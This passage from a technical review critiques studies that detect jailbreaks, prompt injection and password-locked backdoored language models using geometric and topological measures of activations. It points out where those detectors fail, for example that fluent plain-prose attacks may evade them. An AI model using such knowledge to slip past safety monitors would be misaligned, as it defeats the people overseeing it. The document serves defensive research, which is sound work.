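Between the two probes, dimension is slightly worse on MALICIOUS, clearly worse on ATTACK and far better on JAILBREAK. The last result is hard to reconcile with a second experiment, which tested prompts in narrower length bands:

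| Collection and probe | 100–200 tokens | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | 500–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS, dimension | 79% | 85% | 87% | 91% | 97% |
| MALICIOUS, entropy | 97% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 92% |
| JAILBREAK, dimension | 60% | 68% | 59% | 68% | – |
| JAILBREAK, entropy | 94% | 93% | 88% | 98% | – |
| ATTACK, dimension | 89% | 89% | 89% | 88% | 97% |
| ATTACK, entropy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 88% |

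The entropy probe does better in every comparison below 500 tokens, usually by a wide margin, but the order reverses at exactly 500. The reversal can't come from the estimator alone, because the entropy probe gets worse at the same point.

The results would be consistent, and the entropy probe would lead throughout, if the two probes' labels were swapped in the 500–600 band and in the JAILBREAK row of the main results. This explanation is a guess, but rerunning the released code should confirm or refute it. Until then, the 92% on JAILBREAK is weak evidence for dimension.

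The length bands help with the length problem. Prompts of 400 to 500 tokens differ in length by at most a quarter, and the dimension probe still reached 91% on MALICIOUS and 88% on ATTACK, so length can't explain most of that accuracy. Genre could, because the harmless half of ATTACK consists of Pile documents, and the probe may have learned to tell instructions to a chatbot from articles and code. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the probe on one collection and tested it on the others, and report that it transferred well, particularly from MALICIOUS and ATTACK. A quirk of one collection is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, but all three could share the same difference in genre.

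### CurvaLID, step by step

CurvaLID (the paper is now titled *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension*) trains its own small text network and measures geometry there, rather than in the activations of the model it protects. It can therefore screen prompts for any model, including one whose activations are inaccessible, but its results don't show what an attack does inside that model.

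Yung and colleagues first measured local dimension among the words of a prompt, using vectors from RoBERTa, an older language model. The dimension averaged around 10 for most collections, harmless or not. The nearest neighbours of most words were "the", "to", commas and full stops. Removing these made the estimates steadier but didn't separate the classes, so the final method measures dimension between prompts instead of within them.

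The text network is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sequence of word vectors. It is trained to identify which of four harmless datasets a prompt came from (Orca, MMLU, AlpacaEval or TruthfulQA), a task unrelated to attacks.

Near its output, the network summarises the whole prompt in a single vector. CurvaLID finds the nearest neighbours of that vector among other prompts and computes

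dimension = *a* / (*b* − *a*)

where *a* is the average distance to the neighbours and *b* the distance to the farthest of them. If *b* is 10, an average of 5 gives a dimension of 1 and an average of 9 gives 9. (The paper's formal definition also multiplies by the number of neighbours, while its pseudocode doesn't, so the values aren't comparable with those from other studies.) The result averaged 19.5 for attacks and 3.5 for harmless prompts.

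The curvature measure uses the network's two convolutional layers, which still have a separate vector for each position in the text. For consecutive vectors *u* and *v*, it is

curvature = angle between *u* and *v* / (1/|*u*| + 1/|*v*|)

Two vectors of length 2 at an angle of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) have a curvature of 1.05, and doubling both lengths doubles it to 2.1. Ordinary curvature decreases when a path is enlarged, because the path bends more gently. Yung and colleagues used inverse lengths because they hypothesized that longer vectors carry more meaning. Their formula also compares the points' directions from the origin, so it gives positive curvature to (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), even though these points lie on a straight line. The result is better thought of as a score for how sharply the text changes from word to word. The score averaged 41% higher for attacks in the first convolutional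 layer and 37% higher in the second, but only about 10% higher in the original word vectors.

CurvaLID trains a small neural classifier on labelled examples to separate attacks from harmless prompts, using three numbers per prompt: one dimension and the average curvature in each of the two layers. The main experiment used 1,200 harmless prompts and 1,319 attacks of four kinds: GCG, role-play jailbreaks (DAN), machine-written harmful prompts (SAP), and MathAttack, which alters maths problems so that models get them wrong. CurvaLID caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts. The dimension alone reached 96% accuracy, compared with 78% for the curvature from either layer.

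The training task probably explains why the dimension works so well. A network trained only to tell four collections of harmless prompts apart should map each one to a tight cluster. A prompt from anywhere else is likely to land between the clusters, with all its neighbours at similar distances, which the formula converts to a high dimension. If so, CurvaLID mostly detects text that doesn't resemble its four collections.

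### Malice or unusual text?

Harmless prompts can also have high dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues found that replacing a tenth of the words in an encyclopedia article raises its dimension, though the article remains harmless. It is uncertain whether malicious prompts have higher dimension than harmless ones. Viswanathan and colleagues don't report that they do, and their probe can use any difference between profiles. A fluent jailbreak with low surprisal might well have a lower dimension.

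Yung and colleagues did more to test harmless text that differs from the training set:

| Harmless prompts | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| From all four training collections | 1.6% | 100% |
| From two collections left out of training | 5.9% | 100% |
| Only those over 106 characters | 1.9% | 100% |
| With one misspelled word per sentence | 1.5% | 99.5% |

Spelling mistakes made no difference, which is a point in CurvaLID's favour. Unfamiliar collections raised the false positive rate almost fourfold to 5.9%, as we would expect of a detector that reacts to novelty, but CurvaLID was still far from flagging everything new. The length test is weak, because 106 characters is only about 20 words and role-play jailbreaks often run to several hundred. CurvaLID caught at least 98% of harmful requests in each of nine languages other than English, but the harmless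 prompts in that test came from the same four English collections, so a detector that flagged every foreign language would have scored just as well.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which neither of these studies did, using a signal closely related to the entropy probe. It computes the entropy of the next-token prediction at every position in a prompt, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and scores how consistently the entropy falls from one token to the next (or rises, in Gemma). The table shows the average AUROC for distinguishing harmful requests from two kinds of harmless prompt.

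| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.76 | 0.44 |

On all three models, harmless prompts such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste" tended to look more harmful than the harmful ones. The paper concludes that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful.

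Prompt length may be part of the reason. The harmless lookalikes are mostly single short sentences, like the requests in AdvBench, whereas ordinary chat prompts vary more. The worst result on Llama, an AUROC of 0.09, was on StrongREJECT, whose harmful requests tend to be longer than AdvBench's. We would expect this pattern if the score mainly picked out short prompts. The study leaves comparisons with length and perplexity to future work, so this remains open.

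The collapse shows that a measure can reach an AUROC of 0.94 against ordinary prompts without carrying any information about harm. It doesn't prove that dimension would fail in the same way. Entropy and dimension are related but not interchangeable, and these harmful requests were plain, without the role-play or strange suffixes of a real jailbreak.

A better test would hold the form of the attack fixed and change only the request. Researchers could put a gardening question into a DAN template, or append a GCG suffix to a request for a cake recipe, and see whether the detector still flags the prompt. If it did, it would be detecting the form of the attack. It could still be a useful filter, since harmless requests rarely take these forms, but it would probably miss an attack written in plain, fluent prose.

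## How persistent homology turns activations into a barcode

Persistent homology describes how a whole cloud of points connects at every distance, whereas intrinsic dimension describes how the space around a single point fills up. Persistent homology comes from topology, the study of features of shape that survive stretching and bending. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example that stretching cannot turn a 0 into an 8, because the 0 has one loop and the 8 has two. Homology is the algebra that counts a shape's separate pieces, loops and hollow cavities.

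A finite set of points has no interesting topology by itself. A batch of 4,096 different activations, for example, is 4,096 separate pieces with no loops. Other structure appears only when we connect points that are close to each other. Persistent homology tries every distance for connecting points, instead of choosing one, and records how the topology changes as the distance grows.

### Connecting the points

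The Vietoris–Rips complex has an edge between every two points that are at most a chosen distance ε apart. It also has a filled triangle wherever all three edges are present, a solid tetrahedron wherever all six edges are present, and so on. Formally, it contains every subset of points whose largest pairwise distance is at most ε. Building it requires only a table of pairwise distances, so the construction is the same in two dimensions as in 4,096. *Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) traces the complex to Leopold Vietoris, who used it to define homology for general spaces, and Eliyahu Rips, who used it to study groups.

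At ε = 0, every point is its own cluster. As ε grows, two clusters merge when an edge first joins them. An edge between two points already in the same cluster can close a loop, which lasts until triangles cover the hole inside it. Many closed paths can run around the same hole, but homology counts them as one loop if triangles fill the gap between them.

The barcode has one bar for each feature, running from the ε where it appears (its birth) to the ε where it vanishes (its death). The bars for clusters, or 0-bars, all start at 0, and one ends each time two clusters merge. The bars for loops, or 1-bars, start later. Cavities would give 2-bars, but Fay and colleagues consider only clusters and loops.

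Some papers record the radius of a ball growing around each point instead of the length of the edge. Two balls touch when their radius is half the distance between their centres, so every scale in those papers is half as large. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) uses this convention. All scales below are edge lengths.

### The corners of a square

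Adjacent corners of a square with side 1 are 1 apart, and opposite corners are √2, or about 1.41, apart.

| ε | Edges present | Clusters | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to just under 1.41 | The four sides | 1 | 1 |
| 1.41 and above | All six | 1 | 0 |

At ε = 1, all four sides appear. Three of them merge the four clusters into one, and the fourth closes the loop. At ε = 1.41, the diagonals appear and triangles fill the square. The barcode has three 0-bars from 0 to 1, one 0-bar that never ends because a single cluster always remains, and one 1-bar from 1 to 1.41.

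If we enlarge the square from a side of 1 to a side of 1.5, the three finite 0-bars end at 1.5 and the 1-bar runs from 1.5 to 2.12. Every finite bar is 50% longer, although the shape is the same. Stretching the original square into a 1 by 1.5 rectangle still leaves one loop, but its bar shrinks from 0.41 to 0.30. Barcodes therefore depend on size and proportion as well as topology. Activation vectors in language models usually get longer with depth, so bar lengths at layer 5 and layer 30 are not directly comparable.

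Removing one corner has a bigger effect. The remaining three points are 1, 1 and 1.41 apart, and the edge that would close a loop appears just as the triangle fills in. This happens with any three points, so a loop needs at least four. The barcode now has two finite 0-bars and no 1-bar.

A cloud of *n* distinct points always has *n* 0-bars, and a larger sample from the same source will usually have more loops, so we can't compare clouds of different sizes directly. In one small test, Fay and colleagues compare a clean cloud with 64 0-bars and 12 loops to an attack cloud with 50 0-bars and 4 loops. Some of the drop in loops may come from having fewer points. In their main experiments, they avoid this problem by giving every cloud 4,096 points.

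### Clusters and the minimum spanning tree

The finite 0-bars correspond to the *n* − 1 edges of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the points. Kruskal's algorithm (1956) builds this tree by going through all pairs of points from nearest to farthest and keeping an edge only if it joins two separate clusters. The finite 0-bars end at exactly these edges, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this argument to prove the correspondence.

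For example, suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7. Their minimum spanning tree joins neighboring points with edges of length 1, 2 and 4, so the finite 0-bars end at those values. These are also the merging distances in single-linkage clustering, a standard way of grouping data, as *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes.

The mean length of the finite 0-bars is therefore the length of the tree divided by *n* − 1. It measures how spread out the points are and can be computed without topology. It was the most informative feature in Fay and colleagues' study of adversarial prompts.

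*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortcut to choose the layer at which to steer a language model, which means adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. For each layer, the method takes pairs of contrasting prompts, subtracts one prompt's activation from the other's, and adds up the 0-bars of the resulting cloud of differences by measuring its spanning tree.

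They also warn that one long edge can dominate the total. Suppose 100 points form two tight groups of 50, with neighbours 1 apart inside each group and a gap of 100 between the groups. The tree has 98 edges of length 1 and one of length 100. The mean length is 2, though the median is 1, and the long edge makes up just over half of the total. Nguyen and colleagues report the longest edge's share of the total alongside the score, which seems sensible for anyone who uses 0-bars.

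Mean 0-bar length also depends on the number of points, but only weakly in high dimensions. The growth law behind intrinsic dimension implies that doubling the number of points in an *m*-dimensional cloud divides typical gaps by 2^(1/*m*). That shortens the bars by 29% in two dimensions but by less than 2% in 40, roughly the dimension Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for clouds of last tokens. The number of loops also depends on the number of points, and high dimension does not weaken that dependence in the same way.

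The total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation, is an even simpler measure of spread. The mean squared distance between two random points is twice the total variance. In a high-dimensional cloud most distances are similar, so the tree's edges and the total variance may carry much the same information. A study that finds a signal in 0-bars should check whether the same signal appears in the total variance alone.

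### From bars to features

A classifier needs a fixed number of inputs, while a barcode is a list whose length varies. The usual solution is to summarise it. If bar *i* runs from *b*ᵢ to *d*ᵢ, its length, or persistence, is

ℓᵢ = *d*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ

The mean length of *n* bars is *L*/*n*, where *L* = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ is the total persistence. Persistent entropy measures how evenly this total is divided among the bars:

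*E* = −Σ (ℓᵢ/*L*) ln(ℓᵢ/*L*)

According to *Separating Topological Noise from Features using Persistent Entropy* (2016), persistent entropy lies between 0 and ln *n*, and reaches its maximum when all *n* bars are equally long. Three bars of length 1 have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, while bars of length 1, 2 and 4 have an entropy of 0.96. The definition assumes that every bar is finite, as *On the stability of persistent entropy and new summary functions for TDA* (2018) notes, so the 0-bar that never ends must be removed.

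The table applies these summaries to the three small clouds from the square example, leaving out the infinite bar.

| Summary | Unit square | Square with side 1.5 | Three corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 0-bars | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean length of 0-bars | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total persistence of 0-bars | 3 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Entropy of 0-bars | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Number of 1-bars | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Length of the 1-bar | 0.41 | 0.62 | – |
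| Birth divided by death of the 1-bar | 0.71 | 0.71 | – |

Counts, entropy and the ratio of birth to death ignore scale. *The Topological Stability Index* (2026) notes that two barcodes whose bars divide their total length in the proportions 1/3 and 2/3 have equal entropy, whatever their overall size. But entropy does depend on the number of bars. A thousand loops with equally long bars have an entropy of 6.9, and 500 have 6.2, so when one cloud has both more loops and higher entropy, the two results may reflect the same difference. Dividing entropy by ln *n*, where *n* is the number of bars, would help to separate them.

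Fay and colleagues turn each barcode into 41 numbers. They take seven statistics (mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and the three quartiles) of each of five quantities: the deaths of the 0-bars, and the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of the 1-bars. This gives 35 numbers, and the other six are the count, total persistence and entropy for each kind of bar. Ten of the 41 numbers come from 0-bars, so those ten can be computed from a spanning tree alone.

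Many of the 41 features are correlated, so the researchers discard any that have a correlation above 0.5 with one they have kept. For Mistral 7B, this leaves four to nine features, depending on the layer. The number of 0-bars is kept at every layer, although it should be the same for every cloud of 4,096 points. A constant feature doesn't correlate with any other, so it passes the filter but doesn't help the classifier.

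Athreya and Rosen (2025) point out in *HOLE* that all these summaries discard the link between a bar and the points that produced it. Their tool, which displays the clusters in a classifier's activations, keeps that link so that a user can see which classes merge and when. A detector built on summaries can flag a batch but can't identify which prompts to remove.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

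The main theoretical argument for barcodes is that small movements of the points change them only a little. To make this precise, match each bar in one barcode with a bar in the other so that the largest shift in any endpoint is as small as possible. A bar without a partner can shrink to nothing, at a cost of half its length. The largest shift in the best matching is the bottleneck distance. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, prove that

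bottleneck distance ≤ 2 × Gromov–Hausdorff distance

The Gromov–Hausdorff distance between two clouds is half the largest difference between corresponding pairwise distances, under the matching of points that makes this difference smallest. If no point moves by more than δ, no pairwise distance changes by more than 2δ, so no endpoint in the barcode has to shift by more than 2δ. This bound is tight, because moving each of two points δ directly away from the other lengthens their 0-bar by exactly 2δ.

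If each corner of the unit square moves by at most 0.05, the loop appears by 1.1 and lasts until at least 1.31, so its bar is at least 0.21 long.

The guarantee covers movements of activations, but an attacker controls the input, and a change too small for a person to notice can move an image's activation a long way. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured this in the last convolutional layer of image classifiers. Many adversarial images lay unusually far from real images of their original class, and the great majority had moved much closer to the attacker's target class. Such large movements help detection, since a barcode that barely responded to an attack would be useless, but they also mean the theorem is not evidence that a barcode detector is robust to attackers.

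The theorem also gives only an upper limit on how much the barcode changes. Activations can move a long way without changing the barcode, because it depends only on the distances between them. If an attack adds the same vector to every activation in a batch, those distances don't change, so the barcode stays the same. A linear probe could easily detect that shift if the vector has a large enough component along the probe's direction. The two methods miss different changes, which is a reasonable argument for using both.

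Adding a point can change the barcode more than moving one, because the new point may be far from all the others. A fifth point at the centre of the unit square is 0.71 from each corner. When the sides appear at ε = 1, each one immediately completes a triangle with the centre, so the loop is filled as soon as it forms. The extra point therefore removes the only 1-bar, and it also shortens all the finite 0-bars.

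### Noise in many dimensions

Noise that is small in every coordinate can still be large overall. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, placed points on a circle of radius 1 in a 50-dimensional space and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each coordinate. The true loop no longer stood out from the spurious ones in the barcode.

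The noise moves a typical point by 0.25 × √50, or about 1.8, which is more than the radius of the circle. Two points that were side by side end up about 2.5 apart, and two that were on opposite sides end up about 3.2 apart. Because these distances are so similar, edges across the circle appear soon after edges along it. The stability theorem's bound is now about 3.5, and a unit circle's 1-bar is at most about 1.7 long, so the loop can disappear without violating the theorem.

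Hiraoka and colleagues prove a general version for a fixed number of points as the dimension grows. The error in the 0-bars grows with the square root of the dimension, and the error in the 1-bars does not shrink to zero.

Damrich and colleagues recovered the circle by replacing straight-line distance with distances based on random walks between neighbouring points. Fay and colleagues used straight-line distance. It is unclear how badly this problem affects activations, because they differ from a clean circle with equal noise in every direction and their intrinsic dimension is far below 4,096. Many of the loops in a real activation cloud probably come from random spacing, which produces loops in any large scattered cloud, rather than from holes in an underlying surface. A difference in loop counts between two equally large clouds is still evidence that their points are arranged differently.

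### The cost of counting loops

Finding the 0-bars takes roughly *n*² steps once the distances are known. Zhang, Xiao and Wang (2020), in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes*, note that no known algorithm finds loops in as few steps. Loops are harder because there are so many triangles to consider. A cloud of 4,096 points has about 8.4 million possible edges and 11.4 billion possible triangles, any of which might close a hole.

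The standard method sets up a matrix with a row for each edge and a column for each triangle, then simplifies it much like Gaussian elimination, the textbook procedure for solving linear equations. The result pairs each edge that opened a loop with the triangle that filled it. At 8 bytes per triangle, listing the columns alone would take over 90 gigabytes. Bauer's program, Ripser, saves memory by recomputing parts of the matrix as needed, which also proved faster than looking them up.

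Ripser++, the GPU version by Zhang, Xiao and Wang, runs up to 30 times faster than the original. Up to 99% of the pairs can be identified independently of one another, so the GPU finds them in parallel. Ripser++ can also stop early, at the distance where some point is connected to all the others, because no holes remain beyond that distance.

With this software, Fay and colleagues computed each barcode from 4,096 points in about 37 seconds, using about 2.1 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia A100 GPU. They used four GPUs, with two barcodes running at once on each, and computed the 128 barcodes for one layer in about ten minutes. Five layers in each of six models took about five hours.

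Processing 4,096 prompts takes 37 seconds, or about 9 milliseconds per prompt, which is fast enough for checking batches. A filter that added each incoming prompt to a stored cloud and recomputed the barcode would delay every reply by 37 seconds, and one new point among 4,096 would hardly change the averages. The token cloud of a single prompt takes far less time to process. A prompt of 100 tokens has only 161,700 possible triangles, so computing time is not an obstacle.

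## Barcodes of batches of adversarial inputs

Fay and colleagues compared the barcodes of normal and adversarial batches in six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. A simple classifier distinguished the two kinds of batch without error, and prompt injection changed the barcodes in similar ways in most of the models. The similarity across models is more informative than the classifier's accuracy, because almost any detector would be perfect on batches this large.

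The prompt-injection data come from TaskTracker, a collection of over 62,000 examples. Each combines a user's request with a block of retrieved text, and in the poisoned examples the block also contains an injected task from a safety benchmark such as HarmBench. The six models are Phi-3-mini, Phi-3-medium, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B.

To create the backdoor, Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question appeared twice in training, once with a password and the right answer, and once with no password and a wrong answer. The resulting models are "locked" until the prompt contains the password.

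The researchers drew 64 batches of 4,096 last-token activations from each class at layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32. They reduced each batch's barcode to the 41 features described in the last section, dropped features that correlated with others, and trained a logistic regression on 70% of the 128 barcodes. It classified the remaining 30% perfectly at every tested layer of every model.

### Fewer loops at larger scales

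Fay and colleagues call their main finding topological compression. In adversarial batches, clusters merge later, so the 0-bars are longer. Loops are fewer, appear later and last longer. The name can mislead, because the barcode has fewer features but the cloud itself spreads out.

Each cell of the table gives two of these changes from normal to adversarial batches, first in the average distance at which loops appear and then in the number of loops. For the backdoor, the locked state counts as adversarial.

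| Layer | Injection, Mistral 7B | Injection, Llama 3 8B | Injection, Phi-3-mini | Backdoor, Mistral 7B | Backdoor, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 / −4 | +0.0005 / −87 | −0.001 / −4 | +0.005 / −27 | +0.01 / −3 |
| 8 | +0.03 / −119 | +0.06 / −80 | +0.45 / −59 | +0.19 / −14 | +0.34 / −28 |
| 16 | +0.24 / −155 | +0.32 / −18 | +1.78 / −49 | −0.04 / −11 | +0.05 / −135 |
| 24 | +0.57 / −154 | +0.99 / −80 | +6.20 / −117 | −0.67 / 0 | +0.12 / −62 |
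| 32 | +14.7 / −166 | +18.3 / −192 | +1.01 / +136 | −14.6 / −9 | +0.98 / −28 |

For prompt injection, the pattern holds well from layer 8 onwards. The main exception in the table is the last layer of Phi-3-mini, where poisoned batches have 136 more loops than clean ones. In Mixtral, the surviving loops last longer at layers 1 to 24 but not at layer 32. In Llama 3 70B, the number of loops rises at some layers and falls at others, but the five layers tested are all in the first half of the model's 80 layers. Later merging of clusters is the only part of the pattern that Fay and colleagues report without exceptions in all six models.

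The backdoor results fit this pattern much less well. Llama 3 8B mostly follows it, although at layer 16 its loops last slightly longer in the unlocked state. Mistral follows it only at the first two layers tested. By layer 32, loops in the locked state appear 14.6 units earlier, a shift as large as the one from prompt injection but in the opposite direction. The meaning of the 0-bars also changes between layers. In Mistral's classifier, long 0-bars indicate the locked state at layer 1 and the password at the other four layers.

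The classifier remains perfectly accurate throughout because it learns a separate rule for each model, layer and attack, and can use a difference in either direction. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence of a shared signature. Fay and colleagues conclude that the signature is consistent across both kinds of attack, but their tables support this only for prompt injection. A detector that applied the compression rule at Mistral's last layer would label the batches with the password as the attacked ones.

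### How much of the signature is size?

Enlarging a cloud stretches its whole barcode in proportion, as with the squares in the last section, so a single change in the cloud's overall size could explain most of the compression pattern.

Enlargement alone seems enough to explain the longer lifetimes in the published differences. Loops in these clouds are short-lived. In the one small clean cloud for which the paper gives absolute values, the median birth is at 69.4 and the median death is at 71.6, about 3% later. Pure enlargement should therefore lengthen lifetimes by roughly 3% of the shift in births. At layers 16, 24 and 32, lifetimes lengthen by 2.0% to 2.2% of that shift in Mistral and 2.6% to 3.3% in Llama 3 8B. This is only a rough check, because the small cloud has 64 points and the main ones have 4,096.

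The number of loops is better evidence of a change in shape because it does not depend on scale. The lower persistent entropy of poisoned batches adds less evidence, since having fewer loops could explain it. At Mistral's last layer, the entropy gap is 0.22, which is what we would expect if poisoned clouds had 20% fewer loops with the same relative lengths (ln 1.25 = 0.22). A drop of 166 loops would be a 20% drop if clean clouds had about 830.

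It is unclear why the loops become rarer. Poisoned prompts might form tight groups around similar injected tasks, or the whole cloud might fill a different number of dimensions.

Fay and colleagues also measured spread without topology, using the average cosine distance between pairs of activations after subtracting a baseline activation from each. Poisoned prompts were typically more spread out in the deeper layers. Llama 3 70B was again an exception, with less spread among poisoned prompts in its middle layers. Cosine distance ignores vector length, so longer vectors alone don't explain the extra spread. This finding also makes it more likely that a simple measure of spread would reproduce much of the barcode result.

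### Perfect accuracy on batches

The paper compares the barcodes with three linear classifiers on Mistral 7B: linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression. It also tests each of them on activations that a network called an autoencoder has compressed to 128 numbers.

| Layer | LDA | SVM | Logistic regression | Worst result after the autoencoder | Barcodes |
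|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 74.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 62.3% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67.3% | 100% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fay and colleagues find that the barcode classifier generally does better than linear classifiers, particularly in early layers. But it uses 4,096 activations for each classification, while the linear classifiers use only one.

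A majority vote over each batch would make even the worst linear result in the table perfect. That classifier is 62.3% accurate on single prompts. If its error rates are equal on both classes and its errors are independent, it would flag about 2,550 of 4,096 poisoned prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 31. The vote would be wrong only if the classifier flagged fewer than 2,048, which is 16 standard deviations below the average. The barcodes' advantage in this table therefore comes from the size of the batch.

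The LDA column is the more useful result for a defender, because an ordinary linear method can identify individual poisoned prompts almost perfectly, even at layer 1. This also makes the dataset too easy to be a good test of whether other methods can outperform linear ones. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes can separate the classes, and they value the barcodes for explaining how the classes differ.

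### Batches that share prompts

Drawing 64 batches of 4,096 prompts takes 262,144 draws per class, but the whole dataset has only about 62,000 examples, so prompts must appear in multiple batches. If the classes are equally large, each has about 31,000 prompts, and each prompt appears in eight or nine batches on average.

The 70/30 split divides the batches, and the paper describes no split of the prompts. With about 45 training batches per class, around 99.8% of the prompts in a test batch would also appear in at least one training batch. Even with 62,000 prompts per class, the share would be about 95%.

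This is less serious than ordinary leakage between training and test data. For Mistral, the classifier receives at most nine summary numbers per batch, so it can hardly memorise prompts. In a smaller experiment in the appendix, 30 batches of 100 prompts per class were enough for perfect accuracy at layers 16 and 32 in five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the batches and tests on the rest. Those training batches hold at most 2,400 prompts per class, or about 8% of a pool of 31,000, so shared prompts can't explain the perfect scores at these layers. Layer 1 needed more data.

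A more basic problem is that all 64 batches in a class come from one pool. Repeated sampling reliably shows that the two pools differ, but it can't show which difference between them separates the batches. The injected task makes a poisoned prompt longer and often adds a harmful subject. With thousands of prompts per batch, a small difference in length or topic could be enough to separate the classes perfectly.

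In the backdoor experiment, each batch of 4,096 must contain repeats, because the corpus has only 3,347 questions and Fay and colleagues recorded activations only on a held-out part of it. They don't explain how they drew the batches. If they sampled with replacement, a batch would have only about 2,360 distinct questions even with the whole corpus available, and fewer with the held-out part. The 64 batches in each class would then be near-copies of one point cloud, and almost any difference between the two classes' clouds would give perfect accuracy.

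### What a fair comparison would need

A fair linear baseline would be tested on the same batches as the barcodes. The simplest option is to average a probe's scores over the 4,096 prompts in each batch, and another is to train a linear classifier on each batch's average activation. Both would probably classify every batch correctly here, so the comparison would be informative only with smaller batches or batches with just a few attacks.

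Total variance and average pairwise distance are the natural baselines for mean 0-bar length, the leading barcode feature. If either classifies the batches as well as the barcode features do, the loops aren't needed for detection. The reverse test is to rescale every batch to the same total variance before computing its barcode. A version that takes less computation would keep the existing barcodes and train only on features that don't depend on scale, such as the number of loops and the ratio of birth to death.

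Researchers also need to split the prompts before drawing batches, ideally by injected task, so that the test set contains tasks that were not in the classifier's training data. A pool of 31,000 prompts gives only seven non-overlapping batches of 4,096 but 310 batches of 100. Clean examples should include harmless inserted text of the same length as the injections. A wrong password would be a useful control for the backdoor, because a model may react to any unusual string in its prompt.

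### Spread among close neighbours

A second measure in the study, the local dispersion ratio, looks at small neighbourhoods instead of the whole cloud. For each prompt, Fay and colleagues subtract a baseline activation, find the 30 nearest neighbours of the result, and compute the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along the main axes of those neighbours. The ratio is

(λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁

Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 0.5, and three variances of 2 give a ratio of 2. A low ratio means the neighbours lie mostly along one line. The ratio doesn't change when the whole cloud is scaled up, so it avoids the problem of size.

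In early layers, clean prompts had a higher ratio on average than poisoned ones. Around layer 16 the order often reversed. In the middle layers, poisoned prompts had a higher ratio than clean prompts when the model carried out or ignored the injected task, and a lower one when it refused the task.

Fay and colleagues interpret the higher ratio as extra capacity the model uses to elaborate the injected instructions. That is hard to reconcile with the ignored injections, which also had a high ratio even though the model didn't act on them. The low ratio for refusals is easier to explain, because refused prompts probably end in similar internal states, whatever the request was.

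The controls also raise doubts. Splitting the clean prompts into two groups gave almost no difference in the ratio, and so did splitting the poisoned ones, as expected. But when the researchers mixed the classes and split the mixture at random, the two halves differed systematically, in a way that mirrored the gap between clean and poisoned prompts. Two random halves of one mixture should have the same average ratio, so this suggests that the split wasn't random or that the measurement is noisier than it looks. The researchers instead take it as a sign that the measure captures real geometry. Their choice of 30 neighbours is another reason for doubt, because they searched for the number that gave the largest gap between the classes.

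### One point per neuron

The same study also builds a barcode from a single prompt, using a new kind of cloud. Each point is a neuron (one of the numbers in the activation), plotted with its value at one layer on the horizontal axis and its value at the next layer on the vertical axis. For Mistral, this gives 4,096 points in a plane. Because each layer adds to the existing vector, most neurons change little and lie close to the diagonal. Neurons that change a lot lie farther from it and can form loops.

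Fay and colleagues computed these barcodes for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts and compared the total length of the 1-bars. In Mistral, clean prompts had more loop structure in the early layers, but it declined with depth while that of poisoned prompts grew, and the two crossed around layer 12. Llama 3 8B showed a similar crossover at about layer 15. In Phi-3-mini, clean prompts had more loop structure at every layer. These results are averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind, and the study reports no detection rate for individual prompts.

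As a control, the researchers rescaled the values at each layer to the same mean and variance, then shuffled the neurons so that a neuron's value at one layer was no longer paired with its own value at the next. The difference between the classes disappeared. This shows that the difference depends on how individual neurons change between layers, and that the distribution of values at each layer can't produce it alone. The difference was still clear when the researchers paired layers three apart, but it had mostly faded at ten apart.

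The shuffling control doesn't show that loops are the right way to measure the change. If ρ is the correlation between a neuron's rescaled values at the two layers, the average squared gap between those values is 2(1 − ρ). A lower correlation therefore scatters the points farther from the diagonal, which probably makes the loops larger. Shuffling brings ρ close to zero for both classes, so it would also erase a difference that came only from correlation. Comparing ρ between the classes would test this explanation directly, without any topology.

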